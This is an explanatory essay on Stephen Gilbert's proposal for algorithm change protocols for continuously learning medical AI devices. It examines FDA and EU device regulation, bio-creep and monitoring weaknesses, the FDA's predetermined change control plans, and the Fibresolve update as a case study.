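# Stephen Gilbert on Algorithm Change Protocols for Medical AI That Keeps Learning

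## Why medical device rules fit learning models badly

Medical machine learning software finds patterns in the records or images of past patients and uses them to make predictions about new ones, such as whether an X-ray shows a tumor or a hospital patient is developing sepsis. Its makers can often improve it by retraining it on more data. Medical device law in the United States and the European Union dates from a time when products changed slowly, and it usually requires a new examination for an important change. This works tolerably when a scanner gets a new part, but badly for software that could improve every month, or even every hour.

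To address this problem, Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021) argued in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* that regulators should approve a product together with limits on how it may later change and a procedure for changing it, the "algorithm change protocol". Stephen Gilbert, the lead author, then worked at both Ada Health, a Berlin company that makes symptom-checking software, and the Technical University of Dresden. In March 2022 he became the university's professor of medical device regulatory science, and he discussed his move from business back into academia in its *Innovative Medizinprodukte schneller zum Patienten bringen* (2022).

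The paper is a Viewpoint, an opinion article, and contains no experiment. Gilbert and three of his five coauthors hold or have held jobs, contracts or shares at Ada Health. Another coauthor, Andrea Biasiucci, owns shares in neurotechnology and regulatory consulting companies. The disclosure statement ends by attributing an interest in Ada Health to all six. A company with medical software stands to gain from easier updates. That is a reason to look harder at the claims that rest on industry experience alone, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

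### How a device reaches the market, and what happens when it changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk, and software makers reach the market by one of three main routes:

- 510(k) notification, mostly for moderate-risk devices: the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.
- De Novo classification: the route for a novel device of low or moderate risk that has no such equivalent, as FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains.
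- Premarket approval (PMA), for the highest-risk devices: the maker supplies scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes this as the most stringent application of all.

The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency examined each device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same afterward.

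If a change to a 510(k) device "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or is a major change in what the device is for, the maker must file a new 510(k) and wait for clearance before selling the new version. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a significant effect counts whether it is good or bad, so a maker who alters software to improve clinical outcomes significantly will probably have to file. Passing the company's own tests does not remove that duty. The company must compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, so it cannot avoid filing by splitting a large change into small ones. A pure security patch, or a repair that restores the software to its cleared specification, usually does not require a new 510(k).

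Makers of devices with premarket approval similarly need the FDA to approve a supplement before they make nearly any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* puts significant software changes on a 180-day review track.

Retraining a model tends to trigger review under these tests, because the usual reason to retrain is to improve performance. In an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA said it expected many changes to medical AI to involve retraining on new data, and acknowledged that those changes would need premarket review under its existing guidance.

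In the European Union, the maker of any device outside the lowest-risk group engages a notified body, an independent and usually private organization that checks whether the device meets EU requirements. A device that passes this check, called a conformity assessment, can carry the CE mark and go on sale. The March 2026 paper *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* reports that under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), any significant algorithm change requires a new conformity assessment, and that the regulation has no explicit provision for models that keep learning after sale. In 2021, Gilbert and his coauthors found that neither the MDR nor its associated guidance mentioned machine learning, although the documents dated from 2017 or later.

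A full reassessment generally takes many months, according to Gilbert and colleagues. That delay discourages manufacturers from proposing updates, and so does the risk to their existing products. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that a company proposing an update also signals that its current product has a deficiency. If the FDA then refuses or delays the update, the company has to keep selling the product it has just implied is deficient. The safest commercial choice may therefore be to leave a mediocre model unchanged.

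### What changes when a model learns

The 2021 paper defines "algorithm," "software" and "model" because regulators' documents had used the terms imprecisely. An algorithm is a mathematical procedure for learning from data. Software is the code that implements the procedure, and programmers can write the same algorithm in many languages. A model is the result of running the algorithm on data, and it makes the predictions. If physicians label a collection of X-rays and a company runs a learning algorithm on them, the resulting tumor detector is the model. Retraining gives the company a new model, but the algorithm and its code may stay unchanged. The paper therefore notes that "algorithm change protocol" is a slight misnomer.

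How badly the rules fit depends on how the model changes. The tumor detector could be built in three ways. In the locked version, the company trains the model once and ships it. The same X-ray gets the same score today and in three years, unless the company releases an update.

Now suppose the company retrains in batches. Twice a year it adds the X-rays it has gathered since the last release, trains a new model, tests it and sends it to hospitals. Between releases this detector behaves like the locked one. A continuously learning detector would instead adjust itself whenever a biopsy confirmed or refuted one of its predictions. It might score the same X-ray differently on Monday and on Friday, and the company would never have a finished version to submit to a regulator.

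The FDA's discussion paper places these on a spectrum from locked to adaptive and splits adaptation into two stages. In the learning stage, the model learns from new data how to change its behavior. In the updating stage, the maker puts the new version into use. The split is useful because it shows where a safety check can go. Batch retraining leaves time between the two stages for people to test the model. Continuous learning leaves almost no time, so any check has to be automatic or happen after the update.

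Gilbert and his coauthors describe the existing rules as a minor problem for models that makers retrain only occasionally and a major one for models that learn in real time or close to it. They also concede that makers have got learning software through the present EU system, though they call the process burdensome. For this they cite a "developer's response" on periodic manual updates that Gilbert and three others had published a few months before. So the case for new rules is strongest for a kind of product that was hardly on the market when they wrote. All the machine learning devices that the FDA had reviewed by 2020 were locked, according to Gerke and colleagues, and a 2025 survey, *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*, found that regulators in China and Japan also tended to approve locked versions. That scarcity alone is weak evidence against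 new rules, since rules that discourage updating would produce it.

### The update problem

Once a regulator has judged a medical AI product safe and effective, it must decide whether to authorize only the version it examined or to let the maker sell a product that learns and adapts. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) named this dilemma the "update problem" and gave it its standard form in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*.

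Authorizing only the examined version means that patients miss later improvements and that the frozen model can become less accurate over time. A hospital might buy new X-ray machines whose images look different from those in the training data. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The link between what an image shows and what the patient has might also change, perhaps because a new treatment leaves scars that resemble tumors. This is called concept drift. In both cases, the locked detector still gives the same answer to the same image, but more of its answers are wrong.

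Babic and colleagues thought the distinction between locked and adaptive models missed the central risks. Both kinds are vulnerable to drift, shift and instability, in which a model treats two very similar patients differently. They wanted regulators to concentrate on continuous monitoring and spend less effort on advance plans for future changes. Gilbert's proposal relies on such plans but also calls for monitoring.

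Letting the model change freely is no better. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, describe how a learning model can go wrong after approval. It can pick up a correlation that is real in its training data but dangerous to act on, as when a model for predicting deaths learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. A model that keeps learning could acquire such an error while in use, when nobody is examining it. It can also suffer "catastrophic forgetting", a sudden drop in performance that occurs when new training overwrites what it had learned before. And an attacker who feeds false data to a learning model can corrupt all its later predictions, whereas an attack on a locked model affects only individual outputs.

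Hatherley and Sparrow think others had underrated a further complication, which is that copies of the tumor detector drift apart if each learns from its own hospital's patients. The regulator then has to monitor several hundred different detectors after approving only one. Makers can sometimes prevent this through federated learning, which trains all the copies jointly while the data stay in each hospital, but many clinics could not afford the computing equipment.

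It can be hard to tell whether an update improves a device. Gerke and her coauthors discuss an example from the FDA's discussion paper, software that warns hospital staff when a patient is about to become unstable. After retraining, it has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate but can raise the alarm fifteen minutes earlier. If nothing visible happens for that long after each alarm, staff may begin to doubt the alarms and ignore them. Tests of the model alone would not show this. The case is hypothetical, and staff might not react this way, but whoever approves an update, in advance or afterward, needs to know how it affects staff and patients on the ward.

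### What the existing checks miss

Regulators already had tools for watching software, and Gilbert and his coauthors explain why they think two of these are inadequate for learning models.

International standards require companies to verify during development that their software meets its specification and to validate that it does its job. The standards at first demanded a fixed sequence of steps for each release, but later guidance allowed faster, repeated cycles. These checks mainly cover design and code, so a company can write its tumor detector perfectly, document every line, and still have a detector that misses tumors because the training X-rays were poor or the learning algorithm was badly designed.

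The other tool is post-market clinical follow-up, in which the maker gathers clinical data on a device already in use. Because the data comes from patients, follow-up could in principle catch problems that the code checks miss. But Gilbert and his coauthors say it typically takes months to years after a change to produce data on enough patients, and has historically produced too little data for modern learning algorithms. For the detector that gets a new model twice a year, the evidence on one model might arrive after its successor has replaced it. A model that learned continuously would have no fixed version to evaluate. They give no figures for the delay and cite no study of it, so the claim is best read as their professional judgment. They also think makers could adapt follow-up to collect detailed data quickly after each update, and their own proposal depends on that.

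Gilbert and his coauthors' main example of a model failing in use is the Epic Sepsis Model, part of an electronic health record system, which ran in hundreds of US hospitals. It is a penalized logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors while keeping the weights small. Its developers built and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. In 2021 Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that, in an independent test, the model was poor at identifying the onset of sepsis. Gilbert and his coauthors saw this as a failure of regulatory oversight and post-market surveillance as well as a clinical failure.

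The Epic model is a slightly odd example for a paper about learning models because, as the authors admit, it was not adaptive. They answer that makers could use the same method in adaptive systems, and that even a static model should get periodic updates based on monitoring of its real performance, which they say would greatly increase patient safety. The example supports the call for monitoring well, since the model was in use across the country and it took outside researchers to show how weak it was. But it gives no evidence that a model with permission to change would have done better. The Epic model is also clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians, and US law excludes some software of that kind from device regulation. Better rules for changing devices would not help with the excluded software.

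## The 2021 proposal and whether it keeps patients safe

Gilbert and his coauthors defend a design that the FDA set out in an April 2019 discussion paper. The FDA published the paper only for comment and warned that it might need new legal powers to use the design in full. It received hundreds of comments. In its *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan* (2021), the FDA kept the design and promised detailed guidance.

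"Software as a medical device" (SaMD) is the regulators' term for software that itself serves a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. Under the FDA's design, the maker would file two documents along with the product. The SaMD pre-specifications (SPS) list the changes the maker plans to make, and the algorithm change protocol (ACP) gives the steps for making them so that the device stays safe and effective. The FDA called the pair a predetermined change control plan.

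Such a plan could include many kinds of change. A maker might retrain software that reads mammograms to miss fewer suspicious lesions, or adapt software built for one company's CT scanners to accept images from another's. The discussion paper even covers some changes to a product's intended use, such as extending it from adults to children.

For a tumor detector that gets a new model twice a year, the SPS might permit retraining on new X-rays from the same kind of patient, which changes the model but not necessarily the training algorithm. The ACP might then specify who labels the X-rays, how many the company needs for a test, what scores the new model must reach, and how the company withdraws a model that does badly.

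### The safety argument

Gilbert and his coauthors contributed a case for thinking this design safe. It comes down to three premises:

1. The maker and the regulator can decide in advance how far a device's clinical behavior may change without endangering patients.
2. Any change beyond those limits goes back to normal review.
3. Monitoring in ordinary use reveals whether a permitted change is doing harm.

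If all three premises are true, patients are as safe as under the old rules and get improvements sooner. The second is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on the other two.

The FDA's plan keeps the existing system but has the regulator approve a range of behavior instead of a single version. The authors write, "If this is a paradigm shift, it is a small one," although their abstract calls it "a much-needed paradigm shift". Going by their own description, I think the body of the paper understates the change. A regulator who reviews a finished model can look at its results, while one who approves a plan for future models sees only the test they will have to pass.

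Gilbert and his coauthors also say the approach would keep patients safe only if the regulator is "sufficiently involved" in overseeing the monitoring data and judging it against the plan. They don't say how much involvement is sufficient, and the FDA had not settled this either. Commenters had asked how to divide the oversight and how much data manufacturers should hand over, and the FDA replied that it would work with companies piloting the process. Hatherley and Sparrow complain that the agency's proposal even suggests that manufacturers could monitor their own systems. If manufacturers did, and the regulator saw only what they chose to send, Gilbert's condition for safety would not be met.

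### Small losses that add up

The first premise has a statistical weakness, because small losses can add up over successive updates. Suppose the tumor detector starts with a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of real tumors, and the protocol accepts any update that is at most 2 percentage points less sensitive than the version it replaces. The first update may fall to 88%, the next to 86%, and the fifth to 80%. Every update passed, but the detector now misses tumors in 200 of every 1,000 patients who have them, up from 100. If the protocol instead compares each update with the original, no accepted update can fall below 88%, no matter how many follow.

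Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep" and know it from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be not much worse than the last one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) tested whether bio-creep could happen under the FDA's proposal, which didn't specify how a protocol should decide on updates. Their basic rule let a new model lose up to 5 points on sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) if it improved on the other.

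They then simulated a maker whose models slowly got worse. Each new model lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures swapped each time. When the protocol compared each update only with the latest approved version, sensitivity fell from about 0.79 in the first model to 0.715. When it compared each update with the first model, or with every approved version, sensitivity stayed at about 0.78. The simulation was designed to provoke bio-creep, so it doesn't show how often real makers would cause it. But a maker could cause it with good intentions, for example by simplifying a model to make it cheaper.

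The old rules already guard against this, because a company must compare a new version with the last one the FDA cleared. A change plan that used the company's latest update as the reference would be weaker than those rules. Gilbert and his coauthors don't discuss which version a plan should use for comparison.

The original model isn't always the best reference either. If the tumor detector improved to 95%, a protocol that compared updates only with the original would let the next update drop back to 88%. In a second simulation, in which models alternately improved and deteriorated, sensitivity ended at 0.749 under this policy and at 0.799 when updates were compared with all approved versions. But when every proposed model was a large improvement, the stricter policy averaged 0.753 over the run, compared with 0.790 for approving everything.

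Repeated testing is another problem because it gives worthless updates more chances to pass. If each worthless update has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, a maker who submits twenty has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Feng and colleagues handle this by treating the permitted error as a budget that each test partly uses up and that refills over time.

Reusing test data can also make the results misleading. If a maker tests every new model on the same 2,000 X-rays and sees the scores, it will tend to keep whatever works on those X-rays. Scores can then rise while performance on new patients stays the same or falls. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing models only on newly gathered patient data, which is slower and requires someone to keep collecting reliable diagnoses.

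According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), even these safeguards control the error rate only if the patient data do not shift over time. This limitation matters because shifting conditions are a main reason to retrain a medical model. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, changing conditions kept altering which model was better, and bad updates looked good at particular moments. The strict policy then averaged a sensitivity of 0.687, worse than the 0.712 from never updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and let the automatic protocol handle updates in between.

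The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Limits set in advance can prevent gradual decline if they apply to the total change since approval, protect later gains, and are checked with fresh test data. If an ACP lacks these features, a manufacturer could follow it exactly and still make the device worse.

### Whether anyone would notice harm

The FDA's main public record of device problems is MAUDE, a database of reported deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 through 2023. Two types of product, a system for identifying microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports.

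Many of the reports had too little detail to be useful. All of them lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports described deaths, but the accompanying text gave no sign in either case that the device was to blame.

Even if reports were filled in better, MAUDE would still miss some serious problems because it collects individual events. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The model is badly wrong, but no single case can show this, since a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. MAUDE also misses drift, because a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. And doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it without telling anyone.

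This makes low counts hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, lower rates than for other devices on the 510(k) route. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to see.

The MAUDE study is strong evidence against relying on existing reports, but weaker evidence against Gilbert's proposal, which calls for makers to measure performance continuously. Babic and colleagues themselves recommend something closer to that, with quarterly reports on changes in training data and conditions of use.

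*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes difficulties with continuous measurement. The true outcome may take months or years to appear. Worse, a useful prediction can look wrong because staff acted on it. If software warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, staff give fluids, and the pressure holds, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked. Better software may therefore seem to decline faster. Withholding predictions from a random group of patients would resolve this uncertainty but raises ethical questions. Feng, Phillips and colleagues also want an independent body to do the monitoring, since a company that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest. That would make Gilbert's condition about regulators somewhat more concrete.

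### A working version of the checks

*AEGIS*, published by Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues in October 2026, is the most concrete attempt to build such a system. The software examines each retrained model and approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. Separately, it can raise an alarm about the version already in use.

AEGIS was tested on a sepsis prediction model, using hospital records and a fixed test set of 4,067 patients. The original model had a sensitivity of 0.723. In the seventh round of retraining, sensitivity was 0.702. That was above the minimum of 0.66, but it was 0.021 lower than the original and the largest drop allowed was 0.015, so AEGIS sent the model for clinical review.

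This is the kind of fixed reference that prevents bio-creep, but a simpler check would also have caught this fall. The previous round's model had scored 0.809, so comparing the new model with its predecessor would have been enough. In the next round, sensitivity fell again, to 0.697, but AEGIS approved the model. It had detected an extreme change in the incoming data and raised an alarm about the released version, and its rules then set aside the comparison with the original. There may be good reasons to replace a version that is failing in use, but AEGIS approved a model with lower sensitivity than the one it had rejected a round earlier.

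On brain tumor scans, the team used a stricter rule that required a new model to perform at least as well as the latest release. AEGIS rejected all five models that followed its best release, so users kept the earlier gains but received no further updates.

AEGIS also checks for drift by comparing new patients' measurements with those of earlier patients. The team tested this with real records from two hospitals. They measured the ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a batch from the other hospital gets a higher drift score than a batch from the same hospital; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.00 is perfect. The ROC-AUC rose from 0.82 with batches of 25 patients to 1.00 with batches of 100 or more.

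Despite perfect ranking, the detector caught none of the shifted batches of 100 patients at the threshold the team had chosen beforehand. It caught 11% of those of 200 and all of those of 500, with no false alarms. A small clinic might take a long time to see 500 patients.

The study by Afdideh and colleagues is a proof of concept, as they acknowledge. They engineered the later sepsis rounds to trigger particular decisions, so the results confirm that the software follows its rules but not that it would catch unplanned failures. They also used the same test patients in every round, which carries the risk of wear described above. The drift detector monitors only changes in the inputs, so it could miss concept drift.

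### Different versions for different patients

A device could stay within its limits everywhere and still work better for some patients than for others. If copies of the tumor detector learn separately, one hospital's might find 95% of tumors and another's 88%, and both would satisfy the protocol. Hatherley and Sparrow drew attention to this divergence between copies, which they think creates problems for both doctors and patients.

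Doctors have to judge how far to trust a device, which is harder if its behavior changes from month to month or differs between hospitals. Learning software may change faster than doctors can keep up, although Hatherley and Sparrow concede that doctors already adapt to new tools and unfamiliar hospitals. Consent is a problem mainly when the software helps deliver treatment, as in robotic surgery. A patient who returns for a second procedure may face different risks than before, so a standard information sheet may no longer be accurate.

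Making every copy identical could worsen care for some patients, because a model tuned to one hospital's patients may serve them better than a shared one. An SPS can require a single shared model or permit local ones, but someone has to decide which patients will be worse off. The 2021 safety argument does not cover that choice.

### Surveys and A/B tests

Gilbert returned to monitoring two years later in *Continuous Improvement of Digital Health Applications Linked to Real-World Performance Monitoring* (Gilbert, Pimenta and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed ways to watch health apps that keep changing. The review concentrated on products of low or moderate risk.

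One method is to survey users inside the app. Surveys are quick and can pick up confusing screens, unexpected uses and side effects that a formal study might miss. But the regulations do not define a survey, and although they treat surveys as a flexible tool, assessors often push makers for something resembling a clinical study. Surveys are also limited by what users know, so someone whose tumor the software missed may report being satisfied.

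Gilbert and colleagues also propose using A/B tests, in which web companies give two versions of a product to different groups of users at the same time and compare the results. If users are assigned at random, the tests could help separate the effect of an update from other changes in care. The tests would also deliberately create the differences between patients that trouble Hatherley and Sparrow. Gilbert and colleagues would allow them only for improving a product, never where they expose users to unacceptable risk, and want formal ethical guidelines. They admit that guidance on monitoring constantly changing apps is still insufficient.

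Gilbert and his co-authors claim that changes coded by people are inherently "no more or less likely to be safe" than changes made by retraining. If so, it is odd to allow advance change plans only for machine learning. They discuss a British proposal, which they call controversial, to extend these plans to ordinary software updates.

They argue this from first principles and don't compare failure rates. They are right that a programmer can introduce a dangerous bug, and that careful testing matters more than who or what made the change. But a programmer can usually point to the lines that changed and explain why, whereas retraining may alter a model's behavior in ways that only testing reveals. The claim also doesn't show that either kind of change is safe. As in 2021, the authors had a stake in the answer, because Gilbert held share options in Ada Health and Pimenta worked there.

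## How the idea became the FDA's predetermined change control plan

In 2021 the FDA's change plan was still a proposal, and the agency had warned that it might need new legal powers to use it in full. Congress granted those powers on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C (*§ 360e–4* in the U.S. Code) to the law on medical devices. Under that section, a manufacturer does not need to file a new submission for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) the FDA has approved or cleared.

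The section doesn't refer to software or AI, so it covers every kind of device. It lets the FDA authorize a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A company therefore can't sell a weak product on the promise of improving it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older product it was compared with. The FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements, labeling, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

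Another clause guards against drift from one product to the next. A company seeking a 510(k) for a new device must compare it with the version of an existing device that the FDA examined, not a version later changed under a plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

The following April, the FDA (2023) published draft guidance on plans for machine learning devices, and in December 2024 it issued the final version. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the final text stuck closely to the draft and that the most noteworthy change was to the title, which now covered all AI, not just machine learning. Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that the agency had also added a section on version control. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations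 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three-part plan.

These rules resemble the 2021 paper because both come from the FDA's 2019 discussion paper. In a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff traced the PCCP to the discussion paper, and the draft guidance to public comments on that paper and on the 2021 action plan. A footnote in the guidance gives three examples of journal articles on the 2019 framework, including one by Gerke and her coauthors but none by Gilbert. The list isn't exhaustive, so people at the agency may well have read Gilbert's paper, but neither the webinar nor the guidance shows that it influenced them.

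### What goes into a plan

The December 2024 text, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), renames the two documents from 2019 and adds another.

| Name in 2019 and 2021 | Name in the guidance | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| SaMD pre-specifications (SPS) | Description of Modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, the performance expected afterward, and how often and where the maker will apply it |
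| Algorithm change protocol (ACP) | Modification Protocol | The methods for handling data, retraining, testing and releasing each change |
| No separate document | Impact Assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol deals with the risks |

Suppose the maker of the tumor detector wants to retrain it twice a year and make it work with a second brand of X-ray machine. Its Description of Modifications would list both changes, with target scores for each. The Modification Protocol would set out where the new X-rays come from, who decides whether a patient had a tumor, and how the company keeps test images away from its developers. It would also give the pass marks and describe how the company releases a new model and tells hospitals about it.

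In the Impact Assessment, the company has to consider how the changes interact and what their combined effect would be, which the other two parts could miss. Each change might be harmless alone, yet retraining on a mixture of images could make the detector worse on the first brand of machine.

Some of the FDA's recommendations address weaknesses in the 2021 safety argument. The agency recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest modified version. This protects against bio-creep, a safeguard Gilbert and his coauthors left out, and helps preserve earlier gains. An appendix of questions for makers covers the reuse of test data and plans for returning to an earlier version. It also covers old results, such as whether a patient will be told if a new model would flag a tumor in an X-ray that its predecessor passed as clear.

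But these are recommendations and questions, and the FDA sets no general limit on how much performance a device may lose. If a new model fails its test, the maker should record the failure and not release the model. It may run the test again, however, if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. That's reasonable when a server crashed halfway through, but the maker decides what caused the failure and has an interest in finding a cause that allows a retest.

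### Which changes qualify

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA recommends including a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patient is the standard case. A plan can also let the maker extend the software to new scanners or phones, add a limited new input such as age, or improve performance for a subgroup of existing patients.

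All the changes must stay within the device's intended use, and nearly all within its "indications for use", the more detailed statement of which patients and conditions it is for. This is narrower than the 2019 discussion paper, which included the possibility of extending a product from adults to children. In one of the FDA's current hypothetical examples, a company wants to use its cancer-imaging software on patients outside the original population, but didn't put this in its plan and would need a new submission.

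Several of the other examples show where the boundary lies:

- A company that makes software for checking feeding tubes on chest X-rays can retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes, as its plan provides. If it teaches the software to find collapsed lungs too, it needs a new submission, even if the new function is just as accurate.
- Software for assessing skin lesions can move to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications. It can't move to a heat-sensing camera that the plan doesn't mention, or go directly to patients when the FDA authorized it for use by clinicians.
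- A company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different method for establishing the correct answers in its test data. It needs a new submission, because it changed the right thing in the wrong way.

The FDA's examples also include a version of the hospital alarm that Gerke and her coauthors discussed. In it, the company retrains the software and finds that it can now predict a patient's decline before it begins, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before. The company can't advertise this ability without a new submission to the FDA, because its plan contained no method for testing such predictions. The submission at least gives someone a chance to ask how nurses will respond to earlier alarms.

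Changing the plan itself also generally requires a submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) gives the same basic rule for the August 2025 version, which is that a change needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or can't meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria. In the FDA's view, departing from an authorized plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could seize the product or seek an injunction.

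### Devices that update themselves

Gilbert and his coauthors thought the old rules were a minor problem for models retrained occasionally and a major one for models that learn in or near real time. The FDA's guidance nominally covers both. A maker must state whether people or software will apply each change, and the expected frequency can range from less than once a year to continuous.

The agency is much more guarded about automatic changes, however. It promises only to "consider" them, notes that they add complexity, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how the software may change itself. In the webinar, staff urged manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency before filing. The guidance describes six hypothetical devices, none of which learns by itself; in each case, the manufacturer makes and tests the changes.

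FDA official Jessica Paulsen told an advisory committee in November 2024 that the agency had authorized change plans on all three main routes to market but had not authorized any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. This suggests the plans had helped with the problem Gilbert and his coauthors considered minor, but not yet with the one they considered major. The maker of the tumor detector that adjusts itself after every biopsy could apply for a plan, but would have no authorized adaptive device to use as an example.

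Versions can also differ between hospitals. The maker must explain which local conditions justify a difference, and the labeling should describe the version each site has. In the ventilator example, the company tunes its software for patients with a particular condition and releases the update only at the sites where it applies. The labeling gives doctors some of the information Hatherley and Sparrow worried they would lack, but it doesn't settle whether patients at one hospital should get a less accurate model than patients at another.

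### Who sees the monitoring data

Gilbert's safety case required a regulator "sufficiently involved" in overseeing the data from ordinary use. The FDA's guidance gives the regulator a large role before authorization and a small one afterward. For each change, the maker produces the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA and keeps it on file. The FDA may not see that evidence unless it inspects the company. If the maker later files a new submission, the agency gets a summary of past changes but doesn't intend to judge again whether they were adequate.

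The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance as they update their devices, and to describe in the plan how they will do it. That description "may include" monitoring in ordinary use. According to the appendix, a maker without a plan for such monitoring should be ready to explain why it isn't necessary. Makers have no general obligation to send the agency performance data on a schedule. Congress let the FDA require notification when a device stops working as intended, but this depends on someone noticing the problem.

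A separate FDA draft guidance from 2025 discusses monitoring plans to detect data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. The FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in ordinary use, including which results should trigger a response, and took comments until December 1, 2025, according to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*. The agency was still asking some basic questions four years after Gilbert and his coauthors left open how much regulators should be involved.

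### Fibresolve: an update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, analyzes chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). Doctors have to distinguish this scarring of the lungs, which has no known cause, from more than 200 other lung diseases. The FDA authorized the first version and its change plan in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version and still uses the 2019 names, SPS and ACP, for the parts of the plan.

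Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1 with a new model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1. IMVARIA trained the new model on the same group of patients as the old one, so the software did not learn from patients it was used on after reaching the market. That kind of learning was the main attraction of adaptive AI in 2021.

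The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. These patients came from the study that had supported the original authorization. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%.

The main test was for non-inferiority, meaning that the new version is worse than the old one by no more than a margin chosen in advance, here 10 percentage points. The team calculated a 95% confidence interval for each difference, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The new version passes if the whole interval lies above −10.

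| Measure | Change from version 1 to version 2 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | +3.6 points | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Specificity | +1.4 points | −0.5 to +3.7 |

Version 2 passed easily on both measures. The results make a large decline very unlikely for patients like these, but they don't establish an improvement, because both intervals include zero. The published percentages imply that the two versions disagreed about only 10 of the 300 patients, and that version 2 was right about eight of them. Ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the gains modest and acknowledge that they are not statistically significant, but their conclusion that the added data "was shown to enhance performance" is stronger than the results support.

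The margin is generous, because if sensitivity fell from 41% to 31%, the software would miss about a quarter of the IPF patients that version 1 detects. The team based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, which was 31%, so the permitted loss depends on how precisely the first study measured the device. A smaller study would have produced a wider interval and a looser test for every later update.

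A second set of limits required sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, regardless of the previous version's scores. These fixed minimums stop a device's performance from declining indefinitely, though 30% is well below Fibresolve's initial sensitivity.

Reusing the 300 patients once probably does little harm, especially since the team kept them separate from the training data. But Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues recommend comparing versions on a locked set of known cases as far more efficient than a new clinical study for each revision. After many rounds of reuse, a good score on these patients would be much weaker evidence of how well the algorithm performs.

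The paper also lists IMVARIA, the product's maker, among its authors' affiliations, so the company's staff helped evaluate its own product. Other researchers can request the models' outputs and check the statistics, but the full training details are proprietary. Publishing this much is still useful for an update that no regulator reviewed individually, because it lets outsiders see how strict the agreed test was.

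### Disclosure and cost

The FDA wants outsiders to be able to understand the outline of a change control plan, so its guidance recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements each change must meet, and how users will be told about changes. Companies may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

If a company and the FDA can't resolve problems with a proposed plan, the agency may authorize the device once the company withdraws the plan.

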